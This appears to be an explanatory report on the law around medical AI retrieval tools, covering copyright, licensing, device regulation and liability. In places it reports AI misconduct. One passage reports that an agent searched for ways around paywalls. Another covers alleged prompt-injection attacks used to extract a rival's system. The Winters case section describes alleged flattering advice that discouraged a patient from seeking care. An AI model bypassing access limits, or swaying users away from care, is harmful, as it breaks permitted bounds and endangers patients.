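It is less clear whether an embedding counts as a copy. The Office says that copying a model's parameters infringes copyright only if they retain substantial protected expression from a work. If courts applied the same test to embeddings, the embedding of a short passage might count as a copy, since researchers have reconstructed short texts from embeddings almost perfectly. The question rarely matters, because most systems also store the passage itself.

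### Facts and wording

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts or ideas. Anyone may report in their own words that a trial found no benefit from beta-blockers, but copying three paragraphs from the discussion section of the trial report can infringe copyright. So can copying a table whose editors chose and arranged the contents with some creativity.

Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the main news cases in New York, applied this rule in 2025. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his ruling that two works are not legally similar if they share only facts and ideas. But in a related case about books, he held that a jury could find ChatGPT's outputs too similar to the originals. Particle News' *Judge lets authors download and output claims proceed against OpenAI* reports that he pointed to summaries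 and to an outline for a sequel to George R.R. Martin's novels. The two rulings are compatible because a novel's plot is the author's invention, unlike the facts in a news story.

Medical articles are mostly factual, like news, but guidelines are a harder case because they also contain expert judgements, such as a recommendation to reconsider a drug after one year. In 1994 the federal appeals court for New York held that copyright protected the price estimates in a used-car guide because they reflected professional judgement. But that case involved large-scale copying, and copyright does not protect ideas or medical procedures. A tool can probably report one recommendation freely. Reproducing a guideline's full set of graded recommendations in the same order would be much riskier.

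### Fair use of a paywalled guideline

A US developer who copies protected text without permission can argue fair use, but has to prove this defence. Courts weigh four factors together. Suppose the tool that uses the heart society's guideline is free to doctors and earns money from advertisements. Its developer has stored the whole guideline without a licence, and the tool answers with a summary and a link.

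Courts start with the purpose of the use. A use that serves a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to count as fair use. The heart society would argue that the tool serves the same purpose as its guideline, which is to help the same doctors decide how to treat patients. The Copyright Office considers retrieval less likely to be transformative when it produces summaries or abridged versions instead of links. The developer would reply that the tool is a research aid that combines many sources. That reply is more convincing when a question requires ten papers than when a single guideline answers it.

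The purpose is also commercial, even though doctors pay nothing, because the test is whether the developer profits from the material without paying the usual price. Fortune (2026) reported that investors valued OpenEvidence, which is free for doctors, at $12 billion in January.

The second factor, the nature of the work, somewhat favours the developer because the guideline is published and largely factual, but this factor seldom decides a case.

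Under the third factor, courts consider how much the developer copied. Copying a whole work usually counts against fair use. But in the 2015 *Google Books* case, the same New York appeals court allowed Google to scan entire books, because a search engine for books needs the full text and users saw only short snippets. A retrieval tool also needs the full text, so its position under this factor depends largely on how much of that text it shows users. A one-sentence answer with a link is closer to a snippet than a page-long summary that includes the dosing table.

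The last factor is the effect on the market for the original. *Google Books* helps developers here too. The court held that a sale lost when a snippet reveals a fact generally doesn't count as market harm, because copyright doesn't protect facts. The Copyright Office responds that answers based on retrieval are more likely to contain protected expression, and that a user whose need is met won't pay for the original.

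Lost licence fees can also count against a claim of fair use. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York ruled against an oil company that had photocopied scientific journal articles for its researchers, partly because publishers already had a workable system for licensing such copies. Some scholars object that this reasoning is circular, since nobody owes a fee for a use that is fair. Courts limit the problem by counting only licence markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". OpenEvidence's agreements show that medical publishing has such a market.

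The developer in this example would therefore have a weak defence, and a weaker one if they had bypassed the paywall. The Office believes that knowingly using illegally accessed works should count against fair use but not decide the matter. Developers may also need to monitor their agents. The Office cites a professor's report that OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches by itself, had looked for other ways to reach paywalled articles.

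### The news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers later brought similar suits. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on questions whose important facts are undisputed. The publishers say the companies took 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). Most of the dispute concerns training, but both sides treat retrieval as a separate use.

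OpenAI's motion covers Browse, ChatGPT's web search feature. ChatGPT turned the user's question into a search query, received links and snippets from Microsoft's Bing, and chose which pages to request. It then extracted the relevant text and wrote an answer with links. OpenAI says that for over 96% of the alleged copies, it received only the Bing snippet and never requested the page from the publisher's website.

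OpenAI mainly argues that Browse takes facts, which nobody owns, and gives them to users in new words. Users don't see the extracts, and the model limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer. OpenAI relies heavily on *Google Books* and argues that losing readers because they have already learned an article's facts does not count as a loss under copyright law.

In October the publishers replied that copying articles to answer questions about the news has the same purpose as the articles, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also say that the companies copied whole articles and have the burden of disproving harm to the market. Earlier, they had quoted Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of giving a list of links (MLex, *News publishers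 move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case*, 2026).

Internal documents unsealed in September support the publishers' claim that chatbot answers replace articles. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*). Microsoft recorded click-through rates to the *Times* and the Daily News group's newspapers that were 83% to 93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing searches. But OpenAI's economist compared individual users' behaviour and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites.

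Both findings could be right. The low click-through rates show that chatbot users seldom open the source, but some might never have looked for an article without the chatbot. Even if the publishers prove that they lost readers, they may still have to show that copied expression, and not just facts, caused the loss.

OpenAI also argues that it had an implied licence. In March 2023 it announced how websites could block Browse with robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. *Times* employees discussed the announcement within days, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block the feature. The publishers answer that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they had objected in other ways, including through their terms of use.

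The publishers also claim that OpenAI's software stripped copyright information, such as authors' names, from articles when it prepared them for training. OpenAI says that any loss was incidental. US law forbids intentionally removing such information if the remover has reason to know that doing so will help or hide infringement. A developer who cleans journal articles for a retrieval database could face the same claim.

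The potential damages are large. For works registered in time, US law generally sets them between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The publishers want the court to count each article as a work:

10,000 articles × $750 = $7.5 million

If a court instead counted each issue as one work, and each issue held 20 articles, the minimum would fall to $375,000.

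The US government also supported fair use for training in a brief it filed in September. The brief has only advisory weight, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), and it offers less support for retrieval. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government asks courts to judge each use separately and distinguishes internal training from outputs that replace protected expression.

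The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made a similar argument more explicitly. On 29 October it asked to file a brief arguing that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. As of 2 November, the judge had not ruled on the summary-judgment motions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

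### Cohere, Perplexity and Britannica

Other suits focus more directly on the answers. In February 2025 a group of news publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, alleging that an "Under the Hood" view in its developer interface displayed the full text of retrieved articles. The allegation matters to medical developers because showing the whole source also seems a good way to help users check an answer. In November 2025 the judge allowed the claim over Cohere's summaries to continue, because the publishers had plausibly alleged that some summaries copied more than facts. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether Cohere had infringed.

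Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued the AI search company Perplexity in 2024, and the *New York Times* sued it in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026) reports that Perplexity advertised its product with the phrase "skip the links", which the *Times* treats as an admission that the product replaces articles. Perplexity argues that courts have long allowed companies to compile copyrighted material into a searchable database.

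The publishers also accuse Perplexity of infringing their trademarks by sometimes attributing false information to their newspapers. A medical journal might make the same complaint if a tool invented a dose and cited the journal for it. This claim doesn't depend on fair use, so a developer who won the copyright argument could still lose on trademark.

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued OpenAI in March 2026. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT reproduced Merriam-Webster's exact definition of "plagiarize" and Britannica's choice and order of quotations about the duel between Alexander Hamilton and Aaron Burr (Angelo, 2026, *The dictionaries are suing OpenAI for ‘massive’ copyright infringement*). OpenAI says it trains on publicly available data and relies on fair use.

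Britannica's second example is especially relevant to medicine. A clinical reference work consists largely of facts, but its editors select them, for example by choosing the ten drug interactions a busy doctor needs to know about. An answer that lists the same ten in the same order might copy that selection even if every sentence is worded differently.

### What a ruling on news would mean for medicine

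If OpenAI wins on Browse, medical developers will have a good argument for fetching openly available pages and reporting their facts with links. If the publishers win, it will be harder to defend a tool that summarises articles for the same doctors who read the journals. Either way, the loser will probably appeal, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

A medical case would also differ on several facts. OpenAI describes Browse as a tool for publicly available pages, while many medical tools keep permanent copies of paywalled journals and guidelines. The robots.txt argument is of little use for paywalled material, since a publisher that charges for access has hardly agreed to free copying. Licences for medical content are also easy to find, as scientific and medical publishers already sell AI companies permission to train on their work. These publishers want such training to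 happen only with "authorization, compensation, and attribution", according to AAP, N/MA and STM's *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026).

The Copyright Office gives public benefit some weight, but not enough to excuse unlicensed use where licences are available or likely to be feasible, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers might argue that better medical answers provide such a benefit.

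A ruling about a legal database may be a better guide than one about news, because clinical reference works, like legal databases, sell editors' summaries to professionals. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross Intelligence did not make fair use of Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points when it copied them to build a competing research tool. Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom* reports that he found the copying was not transformative and would harm the market for Thomson Reuters' product. Ross did not show the summaries to its users, so a medical tool that does show them might be in a worse position. But Ross' system was not generative AI, and the company appealed. In its September 2025 *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief*, the Library Copyright Alliance urged the appeals court to reverse the decision.

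### EU rules on text mining and databases

The EU has no general fair-use defence, but a 2019 directive has specific exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis that produces information such as patterns and trends. Universities, research hospitals and similar bodies may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and a contract can't take that right away. Anyone else, including a company, may copy works for text mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable.

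These rules fit retrieval only partly. Indexing a guideline for software to search looks like automated analysis, but companies may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires, and a retrieval database keeps them for as long as the tool operates. The exceptions also cover only the copying, so they don't permit a tool to show users protected text from the guideline. In 2025 a Hungarian court referred *Like Company v Google*, a dispute about a chatbot's use of a press publisher's articles, to the EU's Court of Justice.

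EU law also protects databases of plain facts. A company that has invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents can, for 15 years, prevent others from extracting a substantial part. Repeatedly taking small parts can also infringe this right if it conflicts with the normal use of the database. A European company that maintains a database of drug interactions could therefore object if an AI tool copied most of it. The text-mining exceptions apply to this right too.

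US law has no equivalent of the EU's database right. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that copyright did not protect a telephone directory's listings, however much work had gone into collecting them. A developer could therefore be free to copy the facts from a drug database in the US but need a licence to do so in the EU, although the EU right mainly benefits database makers based there.

### OpenEvidence's agreements with publishers

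OpenEvidence has avoided much of this uncertainty by signing agreements with publishers, including those of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *JAMA* journals.

The newest agreement took effect on 5 August 2026. *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026) describes it as a subscription agreement that lets doctors retrieve and cite Springer Nature's peer-reviewed content, with a promise of clear attribution and links to the original research. It also reports similar agreements with Wiley and several specialist societies.

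The announcement gives no price, duration or list of titles for the agreement. It also doesn't specify whether OpenEvidence may train models on the content, or what happens to stored passages if the agreement ends. If OpenEvidence had to delete those passages, the tool could lose many of its sources at once.

It is also unclear whether any of the agreements are exclusive. Asplund's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*, an analysis from an investor-research firm, describes OpenEvidence's access to leading journals as "exclusive", but the word doesn't appear in Springer Nature's statement. Springer Nature offers the same licensing programme to other companies, and Wiley has sold training rights to other AI companies, so complete exclusivity is unlikely for those two publishers. An agreement could still stop a publisher from supplying other search tools for doctors.

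A publisher's licence also covers only what the publisher owns or controls. Articles often include a figure or questionnaire that belongs to someone else, and the publisher may have no right to license it to an AI company.

### Sources that are free to read

Many medical sources are free to read, but a developer may need further permission to copy them into a commercial database. The US National Comprehensive Cancer Network, for example, lets anyone who registers read its cancer guidelines, but requires written permission to reproduce them.

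Open-access articles usually carry a Creative Commons licence, a standard set of terms for reuse. The most permissive common version, CC BY, allows commercial use if the user credits the authors, links to the licence and notes any changes. CC BY-NC allows only non-commercial use, so a company that sells subscriptions or advertisements would normally need separate permission. Licences marked ND forbid sharing adaptations, which might include a close summary. A developer doesn't need a licence for uses that copyright law already allows, such as reporting facts.

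PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of full articles, contains all of these types, as well as articles under ordinary copyright. Only part of the archive is available for bulk download and reuse, and the archive separates the articles that allow commercial use from those that don't. When the system splits an article into passages, the developer has to keep the licence label attached to each one, as with retraction notices. Otherwise, nobody can later tell which passages the tool may use.

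| Source | Who can read it | Can a company copy it into a commercial retrieval database? |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY article | Anyone | Yes, with credit |
| CC BY-NC article | Anyone | Normally only with permission |
| Free article under ordinary copyright | Anyone | Only with permission or under an exception |
| Guideline written by US government staff | Anyone | Usually yes, in the US |
| Subscription guideline | Subscribers | Only with permission or under an exception |
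| MIMIC hospital records | Approved researchers | No |

Contracts can also forbid uses that copyright law allows. A university's journal subscription may let doctors download articles but forbid them to upload the files to an AI tool, even if the upload might be fair use. Public websites often have similar terms. US courts disagree about when copyright law overrides terms that only forbid copying, and about whether a visitor who never clicked "I agree" has accepted a site's terms.

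### Coding vocabularies

Some of the medical vocabularies that search systems rely on also require a licence. SNOMED CT, a large international vocabulary of clinical terms, is free to use in countries that belong to the organisation that runs it, including the US, but users must still accept a licence. Users in other countries may have to pay, so a developer who sells the same tool in several countries has to check the terms in each.

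Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) contains the codes that US doctors use to bill for procedures. The American Medical Association owns it and charges for its use. In 1997 a US appeals court held that a dental association's similar list of codes and descriptions qualified for copyright, even though such codes may look like plain facts.

The vocabularies in the Unified Medical Language System have different licence conditions. The system's standard licence permits only limited internal uses of CPT codes, such as research and product development. A prototype that uses these codes can therefore be covered during development but need a new licence when a hospital starts to use it.

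### Data-use agreements for hospital records

Research datasets of patient records have the strictest terms. PhysioNet, a platform based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distributes the MIMIC hospital records that several of the experiments above used. To get access, a researcher must prove their identity, complete training in research with human data, and sign a data-use agreement. The agreement allows only scientific research and forbids trying to identify patients or sharing the data with anyone else. These terms apply even though the records are de-identified.

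The ban on sharing is a problem for retrieval because the system sends retrieved notes to the language model with every question. Even if a researcher stores the records safely on a university computer, they are sharing the data if an outside company runs the model. Under PhysioNet's 2023 guidance, sending the data to ChatGPT or through OpenAI's ordinary API breaks the agreement. PhysioNet suggests using certain cloud services instead, with settings that stop the provider from reviewing prompts. It also treats datasets and models derived from the records as sensitive, which would presumably include embeddings.

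A breach of such terms can be discovered many years later. According to PPC Land, the news publishers' case against OpenAI now includes the claim that it obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles under a licence limited to non-commercial education, research and technology development in linguistics. A company that builds a medical product from a research dataset could face a similar claim and might also lose access to the data.

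### OpenEvidence's suits against its rivals

OpenEvidence has also gone to court, over access to its own tool rather than to the journals it searches. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. In its complaint, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks (inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions) to learn how the system worked and copy it. Pathway allegedly posed as a medical provider in Florida to get past the limits on who may use the tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025).

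OpenEvidence's complaint against Pathway Medical included claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and theft of trade secrets. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* (2025) reports that Pathway called the complaint speculation meant to thwart competition.

In June 2025, OpenEvidence filed similar suits against Veracity Health and Doximity, a professional network for doctors that also sells an AI assistant. Doximity then bought Pathway. In October 2025, OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit but kept the right to refile it, and planned to pursue the same allegations elsewhere (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). Days later, it told the court it had settled with Veracity, on terms that were not immediately available (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

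The Doximity dispute lasted longer. Doximity said OpenEvidence was using the courts to stifle competition, and in November 2025 two rivals accused it of "deceit, harassment and defamation" (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, 2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). All three suits ended without a trial, so they don't establish whether tricking a chatbot into revealing its instructions counts as stealing a trade secret.

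## Medical-device rules and liability for wrong answers

A tool can give a harmful answer even if its developer holds every licence it needs. Medical-device rules determine whether a regulator examines the tool before doctors use it, and liability law determines who pays if a patient is hurt. In the US, many tools that answer doctors' questions from the medical literature can probably stay outside device regulation, though linking to sources isn't enough by itself to exempt them. Courts have barely begun to decide who is liable when a language model gives wrong medical advice.

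### The FDA's four criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including software whose maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. The exemption has four criteria, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and the CITI Program, a training organisation, both set out. The software must meet all of them:

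1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

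In the beta-blocker example, a tool can meet the first criterion if it takes the 57% from a cardiologist's report, but not if it calculates the figure from the ultrasound images, however well it cites its sources.

The third criterion excludes software for patients, so Health in ChatGPT can't use this exemption. Whether it is a medical device still depends partly on what OpenAI intends it to do. OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't replace medical care, but the FDA can also consider how a company promotes its product. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

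The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Under the old version, software had to offer a list of options to stay outside device regulation. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the FDA now won't enforce its rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, provided the software meets the other criteria. The FDA could reverse this enforcement choice without any change in the law.

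### Whether citations are enough

Citations help with the fourth criterion, but the FDA's guidance also recommends that developers explain the software's purpose, the patients it is meant for, the information it needs, and, in plain language, how it works and how they validated it. The software should show the relevant facts about the patient and what remains unknown, according to the National Law Review. For the beta-blocker question, the software should therefore show that its answer relied on the 57% and the 14 months, and flag if the chart has no recent heart rate.

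The FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates, according to the National Law Review. A doctor in a routine clinic may have time to read two guidelines, while a doctor in an emergency department may not, so the same answer with the same links could pass in the clinic but fail in the emergency department. An agent that also changed the prescription would be even less likely to pass, because it would automate more of the decision.

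Poor citations weaken the case for exemption. If the linked page doesn't contain the advice, as the audits often found with Google's AI Overviews, the doctor can't review the basis for it. Even a page that contains the advice may not be its real basis if the model answered from its training and found the page afterwards.

A tool for doctors has a good argument for exemption from medical-device rules in non-urgent care if it links each statement to the exact source passage, shows the patient facts it used and explains its limits. This is a prediction, because the FDA's guidance does not bind the courts or the agency itself.

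### The US rule on disclosing sources

A separate federal rule covers certified health record software, which most US hospitals use. Since January 2025, it has required developers to let users see "source attributes" for the decision support they supply. For advice based on published evidence, these include a citation, the developer, the funding source, and the dates of release and revision. For predictive tools, which can include language models, the list is longer and includes details of training data and testing.

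A revision date would help the beta-blocker doctor, but the rule covers only decision support that the record software's developer supplies. It doesn't apply to a separate website that the doctor opens in another window.

In December 2025 HHS proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. The disclosure duty remains in force unless a final rule removes it.

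### Classification in the EU

The EU has no exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a program that checked a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses could be a device. Software that only does simple literature searches is usually not one.

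In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that reads a patient's chart and recommends stopping a beta-blocker could be exempt in the US but need an outside assessment in the EU.

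The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party conformity assessment. Developers of high-risk AI will have extra duties, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but these don't apply yet.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2021 | Medical Device Regulation |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system |
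| 9 December 2026 | New product-liability rules, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk medical devices, which EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone from 2 August 2027 |

The European Commission has also proposed lighter device rules for some software, so the classes may change before the AI Act's duties begin.

### A patient harmed by a withdrawn guideline

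Suppose the heart society has withdrawn the older beta-blocker guideline, but a tool at a US hospital still cites it. The doctor follows the guideline and keeps the patient on the drug. The patient's heart slows too much, and the patient faints and breaks a hip.

| Defendant | What the patient would have to show | How settled the law is |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently | Settled rule, few cases involving AI |
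| Hospital | It employed the careless doctor, or was careless in choosing or maintaining the tool | Mostly settled, but varies by state |
| Developer | The tool was defective, lacked adequate warnings, or was carelessly made | Unsettled |
| Guideline's publisher | It owed the patient a duty and broke it | Courts have usually rejected such claims |

Against each of them, the patient must also prove that the failure caused the injury. This could be the hardest part, because the newer guideline only advises doctors to reconsider the drug, and a careful doctor might have continued it. Even if the doctor should have stopped it, the patient might have fallen anyway. Suppose 6% of similar patients have a serious fall each year on the drug and 4% without it:

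share of falls due to the drug = (6% − 4%) / 6% = 33%

US courts generally ask whether the failure more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. These invented figures alone wouldn't meet that standard. A recorded heart rate of 35 when the ambulance arrived would make the case much stronger.

A doctor who uses an AI tool still has a duty of care. The patient's expert witness would probably point out that the doctor could have checked the guideline's age with one click. The doctor could reply that the tool showed an old copy without the withdrawal notice, and that careful colleagues relied on the same tool. According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, the American Medical Association (AMA) similarly argues that a doctor may be unable to verify advice based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis.

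A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, but many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors. The patient could also argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it ignored complaints about old guidelines. The patient would need records of what the tool displayed, which many hospitals may not have. Balonis (2026), in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, cites a survey in which half of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals could not produce a complete record of AI access to data within one business day. Balonis works for Kiteworks, the data-security company that ran the survey.

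A developer can be strictly liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but US courts have long disagreed about whether software is a "product". In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI, as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes similar claims that the family of Zane Shamblin, who also died by suicide, brought against OpenAI that year. Failing to remove withdrawn guidelines sounds like a design problem, but the developer would argue that the patient's complaint is about the guideline's ideas.

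Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, warns that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI product works, or to propose a reasonable alternative design, Medical Brief reports. Retrieval could make both easier. A log may show which passage the model received, and the alternative design is to check for withdrawn documents and delete them. Since experiments have shown that models often follow outdated documents, a developer would have difficulty arguing that the danger was unforeseeable. If the model repeated outdated advice from its training instead, the patient would have much more trouble showing where the error came from.

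The developer could also argue that it adequately warned the doctor, who acted as an intermediary between the tool and the patient. In an Alabama case over a patient's death after a heart screening, the software developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim. That software wasn't a language model, and the 2023 ruling doesn't bind courts in other states.

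Exemption from FDA regulation doesn't protect the developer from these claims. The strictest form of FDA approval can block many state-law claims over a device's safety, but the developer of an unregulated tool doesn't have that defence.

European patients may soon find it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by a wrong answer. The EU's new product-liability rules expressly treat software as a product, and a court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The rules will cover tools that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

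In 1991 a US appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. It held that the book's ideas were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021 over a newspaper's harmful health tip. The heart society, as the publisher, is in an even better position because it had withdrawn its advice. The developer might have a claim against it if their licence required notice of withdrawals and none arrived, but that claim would concern the contract, not the patient's injury.

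### How contracts shift the cost

Suppose a jury awards the patient $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the doctor, 20% to the hospital and 30% to the developer. If the hospital's contract includes an indemnification clause, a promise to cover the developer's losses, the hospital also pays the developer's share:

$200,000 + $300,000 = $500,000

The clause only changes who pays in the end. It doesn't stop the patient from suing the developer, because the patient never signed it. Contracts may also cap what the hospital can recover from the developer, for example at one year's fees. If the tool is free to doctors, a cap like that would let the hospital recover almost nothing.

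Cohen expects these arrangements to complicate lawsuits, as defendants blame one another or sue each other for reimbursement. Some states let a patient collect the whole award from one defendant, who must then try to recover the others' shares.

### Winters v. OpenAI

A pending California case concerns advice that a chatbot gave directly to a patient. Scott Winters of Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The suit is reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports an earlier suit that could also count, which a family filed over ChatGPT's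 advice about drugs after an overdose.

Winters used GPT-4o from June 2024 to July 2025, before OpenAI launched either version of its health feature. ChatGPT was not connected to his medical records, and he uploaded laboratory results and X-ray images himself. The case therefore can't show whether connected records make ChatGPT's advice safer or more dangerous.

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that when Winters had dizzy spells in June 2025, ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to stay in a recliner. ChatGPT allegedly told him that his condition wouldn't be serious until he had had at least eight to ten more episodes, and praised his decision to recover at home when people at his church urged him to go to hospital. On 13 July, he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, hours after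 ChatGPT allegedly described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous".

Causation could be disputed here too. His doctors thought immobility had caused the clots, which supports his claim. They also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. In that case, the advice to rest may not have started the clotting, but discouraging him from seeing a doctor could have delayed the diagnosis. OpenAI could respond that emergency staff examined him on 8 June and found him stable.

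The complaint makes eight claims. Four allege defective design or inadequate warnings, and the others cover unlicensed medical practice, unfair competition, Altman's alleged personal role in rushing GPT-4o's safety testing, and invasion of privacy. The privacy claim alleges manipulation of Winters's thinking, not a leak of his records. The unlicensed-practice claim relies partly on a California AI law that took effect in January 2026, about six months after his illness, but it also cites an older ban on practising medicine without a licence.

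Winters wants compensation, punitive damages and court orders against OpenAI. The orders would require the company to end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help, refuse requests for diagnosis or treatment, and destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it. OpenAI would also have to pause its consumer health products until independent auditors found them safe. It launched Health in ChatGPT the day after he sued (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit*, 2026). In July the case was at its first stage, and the court had not ruled on any of the claims.

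### What doctors, hospitals and developers want

The AMA published a framework on 29 October 2026 that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Doctors would be responsible for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise, and health systems for how they choose, govern and monitor AI tools. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't be the last barrier against harm when so much of a tool's development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

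In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular tool, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. The AMA's earlier principles asked for limited liability within existing malpractice law, so the request for new legislation is a significant change.

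The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from this protection. Its argument is persuasive when a hospital requires a tool that hides its sources, but weaker when the doctor can open a link and see that the guideline is years old. The protection could also leave an injured patient with no one to compensate them, which is a good reason to combine it with compulsory insurance. The AMA also plans to work with developers and regulators on standards for how decision-support tools attribute their evidence (AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

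The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the tools' performance, saying that flaws in "black box" systems are hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. OpenAI said in its response to the overdose suit that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care".

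The AMA's framework is not law. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. There are too few rulings in medicine to confirm this, and the developer won in the Alabama case. Unless legislatures act, courts will decide cases like the one about the withdrawn guideline under each state's ordinary malpractice and product-liability rules.

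## How developers and hospitals assess and manage the risks

Liability law mostly matters after something has gone wrong. Before that, developers and hospitals decide which sources a tool searches, who may use it and what to test. Researchers who build medical retrieval tools almost always measure accuracy but seldom examine privacy or safety. Many hospitals now have committees that oversee AI, though there is very little evidence on whether their controls prevent harm.

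### What researchers test

Of the 70 studies that Amugongo and colleagues reviewed, 69 measured accuracy, but only two addressed privacy. One removed details that identified patients or doctors from its retrieval database, and the other added several layers of protection to a Microsoft cloud service. Amugongo and colleagues name three studies that dealt with safety, one of which tried prompts designed to make the system misbehave. In that passage they give the total as 37 studies instead of 70, so the exact share that dealt with safety is unclear. Most of the studies didn't check for bias.

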